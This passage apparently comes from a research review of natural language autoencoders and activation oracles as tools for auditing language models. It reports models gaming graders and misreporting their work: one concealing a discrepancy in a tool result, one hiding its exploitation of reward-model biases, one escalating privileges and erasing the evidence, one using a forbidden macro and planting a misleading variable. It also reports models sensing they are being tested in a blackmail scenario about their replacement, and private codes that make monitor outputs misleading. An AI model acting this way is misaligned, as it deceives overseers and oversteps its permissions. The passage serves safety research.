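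In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation using a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. When it wrote its answer, it attended to both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. This supports what the descriptions said about the calculation. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch,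 not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graph does not test that interpretation in the same way.

### Suspicions of being tested

Developers test whether a model behaves safely in invented situations, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

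To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's transcripts, generated a description for each token, and had another model judge whether the description referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its descriptions did. The judge agreed with the researchers' grading on 97% of 186 descriptions.

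By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

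False alarms alone could produce a rate close to the 5% threshold. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions would count as aware. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The results for SWE-bench and destructive coding are more convincing because their rates are far above the rate for ordinary conversations.

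Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether their measure rose or fell accordingly. They first compared evaluations with real use. They then steered the model with a vector derived from prompts containing statements that a test is under way. Steering towards this vector raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it, even on knowledge tests where the model never mentioned a test.

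The third check was to rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. In one, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise.

The two checks have different weaknesses. Steering adds a vector to the activations that the verbaliser receives. It shows that the NLA can detect that vector, but not that the model ordinarily represents a suspicion that way. Rewriting a prompt changes the text without directly editing the activations, but the verbaliser might mention a benchmark because the text looks like one, whether or not the model represents it as one. An error that explained one result would not necessarily explain the other, so the two together are better evidence than either alone.

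Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as relative. The result depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, so 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks a test is 20% likely, or that it suspects a test in a fifth of cases. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected it. The sample usually missed the short passage about being tested, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test.

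### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The cases so far relied on researchers skilled at using NLAs. A more demanding test is whether an automated investigator does better with an NLA than without one. The investigator's target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to be misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor.

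Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the investigator. To win, it had to discover the common cause of the target model's odd habits, which was that the target knew of these reward-model biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, the investigator won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, it noticed a habit such as the chocolate one and then found NLA descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias.

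SAEs did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. In earlier research, SAEs had helped only when their training data included the invented documents, but here both the SAE and the NLA were trained on general text. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the investigator found. NLAs also did not help when the investigator could search the documents from the target's initial training, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately.

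Even with an NLA, the investigator failed about six times in seven, and it had some advantages that a real audit would lack. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up often mentioned particular biases but not the reward model, so an investigator who didn't already know the answer could easily have picked the wrong layer. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained some information about the invented study. Anthropic would do the same with a real model, but a mention of the study may not have come from the activation alone.

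### Why not just ask?

An activation oracle could answer the question "Does the model think the user is Russian?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer unprompted descriptions, partly because an auditor often doesn't know what to ask. The message here was in English, so there was little reason to ask that question before reading the descriptions. They also give more weight to an unprompted mention of Russian than to a "yes", because the question itself suggests a plausible answer.

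To compare the two approaches, the researchers fine-tuned some of their verbalisers into oracles that answer questions. Rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a request involving electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about why people choose memorable brand names. NLAs also invent details, but the researchers found the oracle's inventions harder to recognise because they were built around the question. These oracles were trained on a narrow set of questions, and better-trained oracles might do better. NLA training helped verbalisers learn to answer questions, but training them to predict nearby tokens, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracles, often worked about as well and took less compute.

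Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar case against asking the target model itself whether it was being tested. The model could reason from the whole conversation, and might connect clues that it had missed when it wrote its answer. It might also lie. The verbaliser receives only a single activation, and its training rewards it for conveying what that activation contains. They offer the first advantage, the limited input, as speculation, and add that linear probes may have both.

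An unprompted description can also use up its few sentences on something the auditor doesn't care about. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, where they used NLAs to find out what fine-tuning had changed in a model. Like Karvonen and colleagues, they had the verbaliser describe the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. The descriptions tended to open with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. An agent reading them often mistook the genre for the main finding.

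On three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on harmful advice, the agent's conclusions scored an average of 2.67 out of 5 with an NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, a method designed for comparing models. An agent that could only question the two models scored 1.80.

The NLA could describe differences between activations even though it had never been trained on them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with the arithmetic behind "king" minus "man" plus "woman", using activations instead of word embeddings. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the fourth word of the analogy, and hardly any named the subtracted one. For most models fine-tuned to keep a secret word, at least some descriptions of the difference revealed it. The best positions were often in the standard text before the user's message, so the fine-tuned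 model did not have to write anything. The word "book" was an exception because the NLA mentioned it for every model.

### Use in later audits

Training a new NLA for every version of a model would be expensive, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs usually worked on related versions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found the same for lightly fine-tuned open models, although reconstruction got noticeably worse for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a version trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

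Anthropic has kept using NLAs in its audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) includes an example in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look harmless. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report another case, in which Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable stating that it had used none. The NLA described the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

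During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to look for cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 still shows significant awareness of evaluations and reasoning about grading, and that it does not always put these into words. Anthropic's interpretability analyses, which include methods other than NLAs, also indicate that the model is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive.

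Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Our New Anthropic Collaboration, Contribution Opportunities, and More SAEs* that anyone can try NLAs for several open models on Neuronpedia.

Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B on tasks that resemble audit work but have known answers. They asked the model to judge an author's age group, native language or historical period, either from a text or from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations on that text. The model was more accurate from the descriptions with almost every wording of the question. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not report when asked. This may matter less for stronger models, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

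NLAs seem less able to show why a model gave an answer. One test is to determine whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer or the model would have made the same mistake anyway. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method raised it much. They also cite a study in which NLAs and several other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. A single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

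### Cost and the choice of layer

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is several times the chip-hours needed for the activation oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. This much compute rules out using NLAs to monitor a model throughout its training, though probes or SAEs might need little enough to do so.

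Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the computation needed by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This works better when the information is spread across more of the text. Models with a secret word tend to represent it most clearly at the start of their reply, so averaging over more tokens made the word harder to recover. In another test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen invented the missing record without saying so. Descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to refer to the invention, so averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the passage.

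They also addressed the NLA's dependence on a single layer. For six of the secret words, an NLA trained on layer 24 recovered the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. They then trained a verbaliser that receives activations from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. It did about as well as the original or better on their other tests, and was better at detecting concepts injected at layer 12. An auditor using it no longer has to guess which layer holds the relevant information, although its training still rewards it only for information that helps to rebuild layer 24.

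## Does a description come from the activation or from somewhere else?

Suppose a target model processes the words "the Eiffel Tower", and a verbaliser describes the activation at the last token as "a landmark in Paris". The description is correct, and the target model may well have represented Paris. But the activation might contain little more than the words. The verbaliser could then recover the words and add Paris from its own training, even if the target model had never learned where the tower is.

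Privileged information is information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. An auditor usually has the prompt and the reply already, so a description is mainly useful if it adds something privileged. A description can be correct without adding privileged information, because the verbaliser can recover the input text from the activation or, as a language model itself, use its own knowledge. In the Eiffel Tower example, the description could come from both sources.

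### A baseline that sees only the text

Millicent Li and colleagues tested for these other sources in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, presented at ICML 2026. They began with questions from earlier evaluations of verbalisers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. They compared three methods, all using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: Patchscopes, a verbaliser trained on the LatentQA data, and a baseline that received the input and the question as ordinary text.

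Averaged over six kinds of fact, the text-only baseline and the trained verbaliser were each right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. With another model, Ministral-8B, the baseline was right 68% of the time, the verbaliser 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

The tie does not show that the verbalisers ignored the activations, because questions of this kind cannot reveal whether an answer came from the activations or from the verbaliser's own knowledge. When the target and the verbaliser are copies of one model, both contain the fact that Japan uses the yen, so we would expect the right answer either way. The same problem weakens the earlier finding that patching often beats linear probes, because that comparison used the same kind of question and a probe has no general knowledge.

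### Recovering the text

The text-only baseline received the actual input, whereas a verbaliser would have to recover it from the activations. To test whether this is possible, Millicent Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama's layer 15 activations. Another model then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone.

This two-step method also averaged 64% when given activations from every token. It did somewhat worse than the trained verbaliser on the two kinds of question about athletes and better on the one about where dishes come from. Reconstructions from a single activation were much less accurate. Even so, with the better of two reconstruction models, the method did at least as well as Patchscopes on three of the six kinds of fact, though clearly worse on the other three. Patchscopes again had an advantage, because it was counted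 as right if any choice of layer gave the correct answer.

A verbaliser could therefore pass these tests by recovering the input text from the activation, though it may not do so in practice. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses this recovery as a method, in which one model reconstructs the text from the activation and a second model answers questions using only that reconstruction. Users know where the answers come from, but the method is designed to convey the input, not how the target model interpreted it.

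Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can also rely on quoting the input text, because the words that produced an activation help to rebuild it. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA.

### People who do not exist

Millicent Li and colleagues wanted to separate information stored in the target model from information stored in the verbaliser, so they created facts that only the target model would learn. They wrote profiles of fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned target models on biographies and interviews based on these profiles, but did not train the verbalisers on these texts.

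The data had three versions. In the first, the attributes suited the names. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, so a name no longer suggested the right answer. In the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table shows how often each method gave the right country.

| Facts that the target model learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbaliser |
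|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows that the trained verbaliser was mostly guessing countries from names, although the first row alone would suggest that it was reading the target model's knowledge. The verbaliser probably beat the text-only baseline because it had learned to answer briefly, while the baseline's longer replies often hit the 20-token limit before reaching an answer. On the invented people, both verbalisation methods scored zero for all six attributes.

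The verbaliser's errors also suggest that it draws on its own knowledge. When it received activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, its answers fitted the original profiles better than the shuffled ones that model had learned. For example, it might answer that someone called Maria Silva comes from Brazil when the target model had learned that she comes from Norway.

Another possible explanation for these failures is that the activations did not contain the facts. A model can learn a fact but retrieve it only when a question calls for it. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the target model's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, while guessing would have been right about 10% of the time or more. So the activations may have contained little for a verbaliser to find.

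The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained the verbaliser on the invented people and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on them. A verbaliser that used only information from the target model would have scored zero. Depending on the attribute, the trained verbaliser was right 12% to 45% of the time, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but even a guess that names an invented food must come from the verbaliser, since the target model was never trained on that food.

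The results were much the same when the target model had also learned the facts. Averaged over the six attributes, the trained verbaliser was right 24% of the time when both models had learned the facts and 27% when only the verbaliser had. The researchers did not design the two experiments as a matched pair, but there is no sign that training the target model on the facts helped.

### Secrets that exist only in the weights

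The study used models with about 8 billion parameters and two methods from 2024. Newer verbalisers have done better on facts that fine-tuning introduced. For instance, the activation oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained sometimes named a secret word that existed only in the fine-tuned model's weights.

In their own version of the test with shuffled attributes, an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right fact 35% of the time, compared with 14% for untrained open models. Some of the oracle's correct answers could be guesses, because favourite sports and board games come from a fairly small set. The open models' score is only a rough estimate of how often guessing works, because these models are also worse at answering in the expected form.

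Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, have better evidence. They took four open models that had trained NLAs and fine-tuned three copies of each, one to hide the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave the copies identical prompts that contained none of these words, and used the original model's NLA to describe the activations. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's secret word at no more than 2.8%. The text and the verbaliser were the same for all three copies of a model, so only the activations can explain why the descriptions named different words.

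For one Qwen model, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found "book" in 40% of the descriptions of versions with a different secret word. Finding it in descriptions of the version whose secret word was "book" was therefore only weak evidence that those descriptions reflected the secret.

Verbalisers can therefore convey privileged information, but these experiments may make doing so unusually easy. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* notes that narrow fine-tuning may have much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to a model's activations, and oracles are good at detecting added vectors. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by making ordinary conversations 90% of the fine-tuning data for two of their secret-keeping tasks. Information that an unmodified model represents only briefly could still be much harder to read.

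### The same words in a different context

With an unmodified model, researchers can change the earlier text while keeping the words whose activations they read the same. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Qwen3-32B worked on a mathematics problem that was either complete or missing a necessary number. The researchers made it continue with the same neutral words in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle activations from those words. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions about whether information was missing, and it never identified what was missing.

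They also edited a model's reasoning so that it would backtrack for a different reason, again without changing the words where the oracle read the activation. The oracle's explanation changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases. In all eight, it repeated a keyword from just before that point, which it could have recovered as text. This is unsurprising, since most of an oracle's training is predicting neighbouring tokens.

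The oracles could answer some questions correctly without activations. When the researchers asked about political topics on which Chinese models give false answers, the oracles did at least as well without activations as with them. These oracles were fine-tuned Qwen models that had already learned the censored facts, and their training seems to have made them more likely to state those facts. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends a run without activations as a standard check.

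The oracles did better when they had to choose among four plausible reasons for backtracking. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at the point of reading. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is just three answers.

### Training that makes text recovery less useful

*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes how to produce training questions that an oracle cannot easily answer by recovering the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a target model's chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. To do well, the oracle has to detect where the model's reasoning is heading.

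The researchers also released a set of tests called AObench, where zero means chance performance. Replacing the LatentQA data with the new questions raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. The score rose to 0.435 when they also trained on text the target model had written, read five adjacent layers and injected activations more strongly. One test checks whether the oracle's answers differ when it is given activations from identical tokens in different contexts. The new oracles did considerably better on this test, which suggests they rely less on the nearby words.

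In a footnote, however, the researchers describe an early experiment in which they trained a model in the same way but gave it the full preceding text instead of activations. It scored about as well as the oracle, though they do not regard this as strong evidence. A firm result would mean that someone who already has the text gains little by using an oracle to monitor the model. It would not mean that the oracle ignores activations, because a copy of the target model computes nearly the same activations when it reads the text.

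The same researchers recommend asking an oracle the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases. Filtering this way removes answers that vary at random, but it would not remove a consistent bias. For example, the earlier oracles kept naming 10 and 12 for arithmetic problems with quite different answers.

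### What descriptions add to a transcript

An auditor normally has a transcript, so a practical test is whether descriptions help someone who has already read it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread `randomNum(10, 2)` as returning values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

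They collected many edits of this kind and asked an agent to predict which ones changed a behaviour. The agent did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or SAE features than with the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The descriptions did affect the agent's predictions, and sometimes they helped, but in other cases they misled the agent or left out what mattered. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. The NLA's descriptions stated this connection explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

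The result of such a comparison also depends on which model reads the transcript. In the tests by Bazzani and Mossing, NLA descriptions helped Qwen3-8B judge facts about an author that Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much better from the text alone. A comparison with a weak reader can therefore make a verbaliser seem to reveal more than it does.

### Does a model explain itself best?

Most verbalisers start as copies of their target model. This makes it hard to tell which model's knowledge a description contains, but a copy may also be better at reading the activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B from the features' vectors, using automatic input-side labels as the correct answers. Another model then scored, from 0 to 100, how well the descriptions of new features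 matched their labels.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own features and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers converted the vectors to its format. The gap was wider for whole activations, which the models had not seen in training. On a measure of how well a description predicts where a direction is active, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50, Qwen 21 and the 70B model at most 34.

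But Llama-3-8B, the target model's predecessor, did as well as the target model on both measures. This suggests that a verbaliser needs activations similar to the target's but doesn't have to be the same model. The 70B model's results support this, because its score on whole activations rose from 13 to 34 when the researchers first trained the conversion to match the two models' activations. Similarly, when Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it was right at most 20% of the time on any kind of fact, while Llama reading its own activations was right 41% to 84% of the time.

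Models also predicted the effects of experiments on themselves better than other models did. Qwen3-8B was right 83% of the time about what would happen if someone removed a hint from its prompt, while a trained Llama model was right about Qwen 58% of the time. However, both models had the prompt, so a copy of Qwen could work out how it would answer without the hint and would not need to inspect its own activations.

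### When an oracle leaves something out

Verbalisers can also fail to mention something that an activation contains. *When activation oracles learn not to read* examines this with versions of Qwen3-8B that each hide one of five words. The researchers trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. The oracle trained on the model that hides "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf", although it might have been expected to become especially good at it.

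The effect was clearest for models that had trained only on the guessing game and gave helpful hints. The ordinary oracle, trained on the original Qwen model, named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. The differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints, whose secrets were harder for every oracle to find.

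General damage to the oracles would not explain this pattern. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". Oracles trained on "moon" did the reverse.

The ordinary oracle's success shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the word. The linear probe that found the secret word inside the failing oracles is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may have learned to recognise each fine-tuned model rather than the word. The ablation is more convincing, because undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored the probability of the secret word more than undoing it in any other group of layers. The information must therefore have reached the oracle, and its training in those layers kept the word out of its answers.

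The paper does not establish why training has this effect. One plausible explanation is that all the activations the oracle trained on contained traces of the secret, but the correct answers had nothing to do with it, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The experiment covers one model and five words, but if the effect is general, an auditor who trains a new oracle on a suspicious model could make the oracle worse at finding that model's secrets.

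### Designing a better test

A researcher can show that a verbaliser reads privileged information by fine-tuning two copies of a target model on different facts, giving both the same prompt, and passing their activations to a verbaliser that has learned neither fact. If the verbaliser's descriptions mention each fact much more often for the copy that learned it, the difference must come from the activations. The researcher should also run the verbaliser on the unmodified model's activations, and without any activations, to measure how often its descriptions mention each fact in those cases.

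Planted facts are artificial, so Millicent Li and colleagues suggest another approach for unmodified models. Researchers could collect inputs to which the target model and the verbaliser respond differently, then check whether giving the verbaliser the target's activations moves its response towards the target's. For questions about context, they can keep the nearby words fixed and change the earlier text. They would also have to check that a text-recovery model cannot recover the change from the activations, because otherwise the verbaliser might only be repeating it.

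The questions should be about the model, not its input. Bazzani and Mossing point out that an earlier NLA test showed the target model a list of questions with one option marked in each, and checked whether the descriptions correctly reported whether the marks were on the right answers, which is a fact about the text. Their own hint test is about the model's behaviour, which one can establish only by rerunning the model without the mark.

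When a verbaliser scores zero on a fact, it could mean that the target model does not represent the fact at that point, or that the verbaliser has learned not to mention it. To distinguish the two, the researcher needs separate evidence that the activation contains the information. A linear probe can provide this evidence if the researcher tests it on fine-tuned models that were not in the probe's training data. A second verbaliser with different training can also provide it.

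## Does good reconstruction show that a description is true?

A description can come from the activation and still be false. When the NLAs in the previous section named a model's secret word, the comparison between fine-tuned copies showed that the word came from the activations, but nobody had checked the other sentences in those descriptions. An NLA does score each description as a whole, by how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against taking a high score as evidence that the description is true, because the training objective doesn't require a description's meaning to have any connection with the activation.

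### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction requires a text to identify an activation, which is different from saying what the activation does. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a lineup without knowing what he did.

Their example is a description with two clauses. The first identifies a state by the words on which it is active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second explains its role, which is supposedly to help the model break bad news gently. If the first clause already contains everything the reconstructor needs, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstructed vector. An intervention could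 distinguish the true clause from the false one, because suppressing a state that softens bad news should make the model blunter.

A description can also be true without explaining how the model reaches its answer. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". The two descriptions would get the same score if the reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each.

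Claims about a state's role do sometimes affect the reconstruction. When Anthropic's researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an NLA's descriptions, steering Claude with the resulting vector made it give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the steering experiment, not the reconstruction score, tested the claim. They also argue that the vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may have reacted as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the original state was a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers, because steering would have affected all three in the same way.

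The argument is clearest in the limiting case where the second clause adds nothing. In practice, a model's activations when it is softening bad news may differ from other activations on the same words, and a true statement about softening would then help to reconstruct them. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the score depends on whether such claims are true.

### A code of two words

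In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly. To see why, suppose a model's activation is $(1, 0)$ when it intends to be honest and $(0, 1)$ when it intends to deceive. The verbaliser writes "honest" for the first and "deceptive" for the second, and the reconstructor turns each word back into the right vector, so the error is zero.

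Now swap the two words everywhere. The verbaliser writes "deceptive" for $(1, 0)$, and a new reconstructor swaps the word back to "honest" before producing $(1, 0)$. The error is still zero, but anyone who reads the descriptions as ordinary English will believe the opposite of the truth every time. In general, if $\sigma$ is any one-to-one relabelling of texts, AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor, then

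$$(\text{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\text{AV}) = \text{AR}\circ\text{AV}$$

The relabelling and its reversal cancel out, so every score that depends only on the round trip stays the same. What a person learns from the text depends on whether the words in it mean what that person takes them to mean, which the score does not measure.

The proof does not show that real NLAs use words in misleading ways. Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and readability may still be correlated among the NLAs that training produces. If they are, something other than the score must explain the correlation. The obvious candidates are the warm start on plain-English summaries and the penalty for drifting from their style.

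Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start affects an NLA's descriptions. As Denamganaï reports, they trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, warm-starting one on ordinary summaries and the other on texts full of implausible claims. The two reached almost the same fraction of variance explained (FVE), 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. Before reinforcement learning, these figures were 21% and 0.08%, so reinforcement learning made the better start worse and did little to correct the bad one. The judge was evidently strict, and nobody checked its ratings against those of human readers, but the comparison between the two NLAs does not depend on exactly how strict it was.

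### Themes and details

The most direct way to measure confabulation is to check the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and judge each one. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a text on Korean historical records but named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the subject of the text.

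The researchers generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text, and found that a claim in the final description was more likely to be true if it also appeared in earlier ones. Checking for recurrence helps filter out random inventions, but errors caused by a consistent bias in the verbaliser would recur too. The NLA that mentioned "book" for models with quite different secret words shows that this can happen.

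The researchers then tested whether the reconstructor could be used to fact-check descriptions. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, it rose more when they deleted true claims than false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to be much use for judging a single claim. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones.

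Šekrst and Geld see this last result as evidence for their view. They argue that a false claim's distance from the subject should matter if the score measures closeness, but not if it measures truth. They add that if training penalised false claims effectively, such claims should have become rarer, and they did not. All the claims in this study were about the input text, so the study does not show how often an NLA is wrong about a model's plans or beliefs.

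### Changing one detail at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used a stricter test, replacing details with false alternatives instead of deleting them. It tested 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where 0 is the score for a mismatched activation and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only about 2% of cases, by more than 0.02 in 4.2%, and by more than 0.10 in 1.6%.

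These figures are lower bounds because the method is not very sensitive. In a control test, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The results also depend on the quality of the edits. Dingeto tried two language models as editors, and one often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which made the claims seem about seven times as important as they were. The reported results come from the other editor, which changed only the intended claim in 99.3% of its edits.

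Paraphrasing whole descriptions lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but hiding their content words lowered it to 0.04. So the score depends on a description's general meaning, and rarely on any particular name, number or quotation.

The verbaliser may be only part of the cause. When Dingeto trained probes on single activations, their accuracy on specific facts was about a third of their accuracy on the general subject, so many of the details may be missing from the activation. For claims that the NLA got wrong, the logit lens ranked the correct word among its top 50 tokens 0.6% of the time at the NLA's layer and 10.1% of the time at the last layer examined. A verbaliser that has to write several sentences about an activation with little specific content will tend to fill them with likely details, and the score hardly penalises this.

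### Private codes

A false detail can also help the reconstructor. Dingeto found such cases in small transformers trained on stories that fill in a fixed template, so the correct description of every activation was known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description placed her at a market with a mirror, and it scored 0.94. Changing the false word "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the true word "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01.

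The verbaliser and reconstructor had apparently come to use "market" and "mirror" as signals for something else, much as in the two-word code. Such private codes developed in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never trained with this verbaliser. Changing a word in the coded parts of a description affected the first reconstructor's output in 53% to 89% of cases, depending on the run, but the second's in only 8% to 23%. True claims kept their effect with the second reconstructor, so it was not just worse at the task.

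Anthropic's researchers looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes based on spelling or word order, but weaker evidence against a code like "mirror", because a French translation would still mention a mirror and the reconstructor might treat it as the same signal.

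Giving the descriptions to another model's reconstructor is a better test. According to Denamganaï, Anurin did this with released NLAs and found that the descriptions remained usable, though the loss was equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Other reconstructors can therefore recover most of the meaning, but each NLA's describer and reconstructor may share some conventions that others miss. Anurin concludes that these NLAs largely summarise the preceding text, often with invented quotations from it.

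### Picking the true account from close rivals

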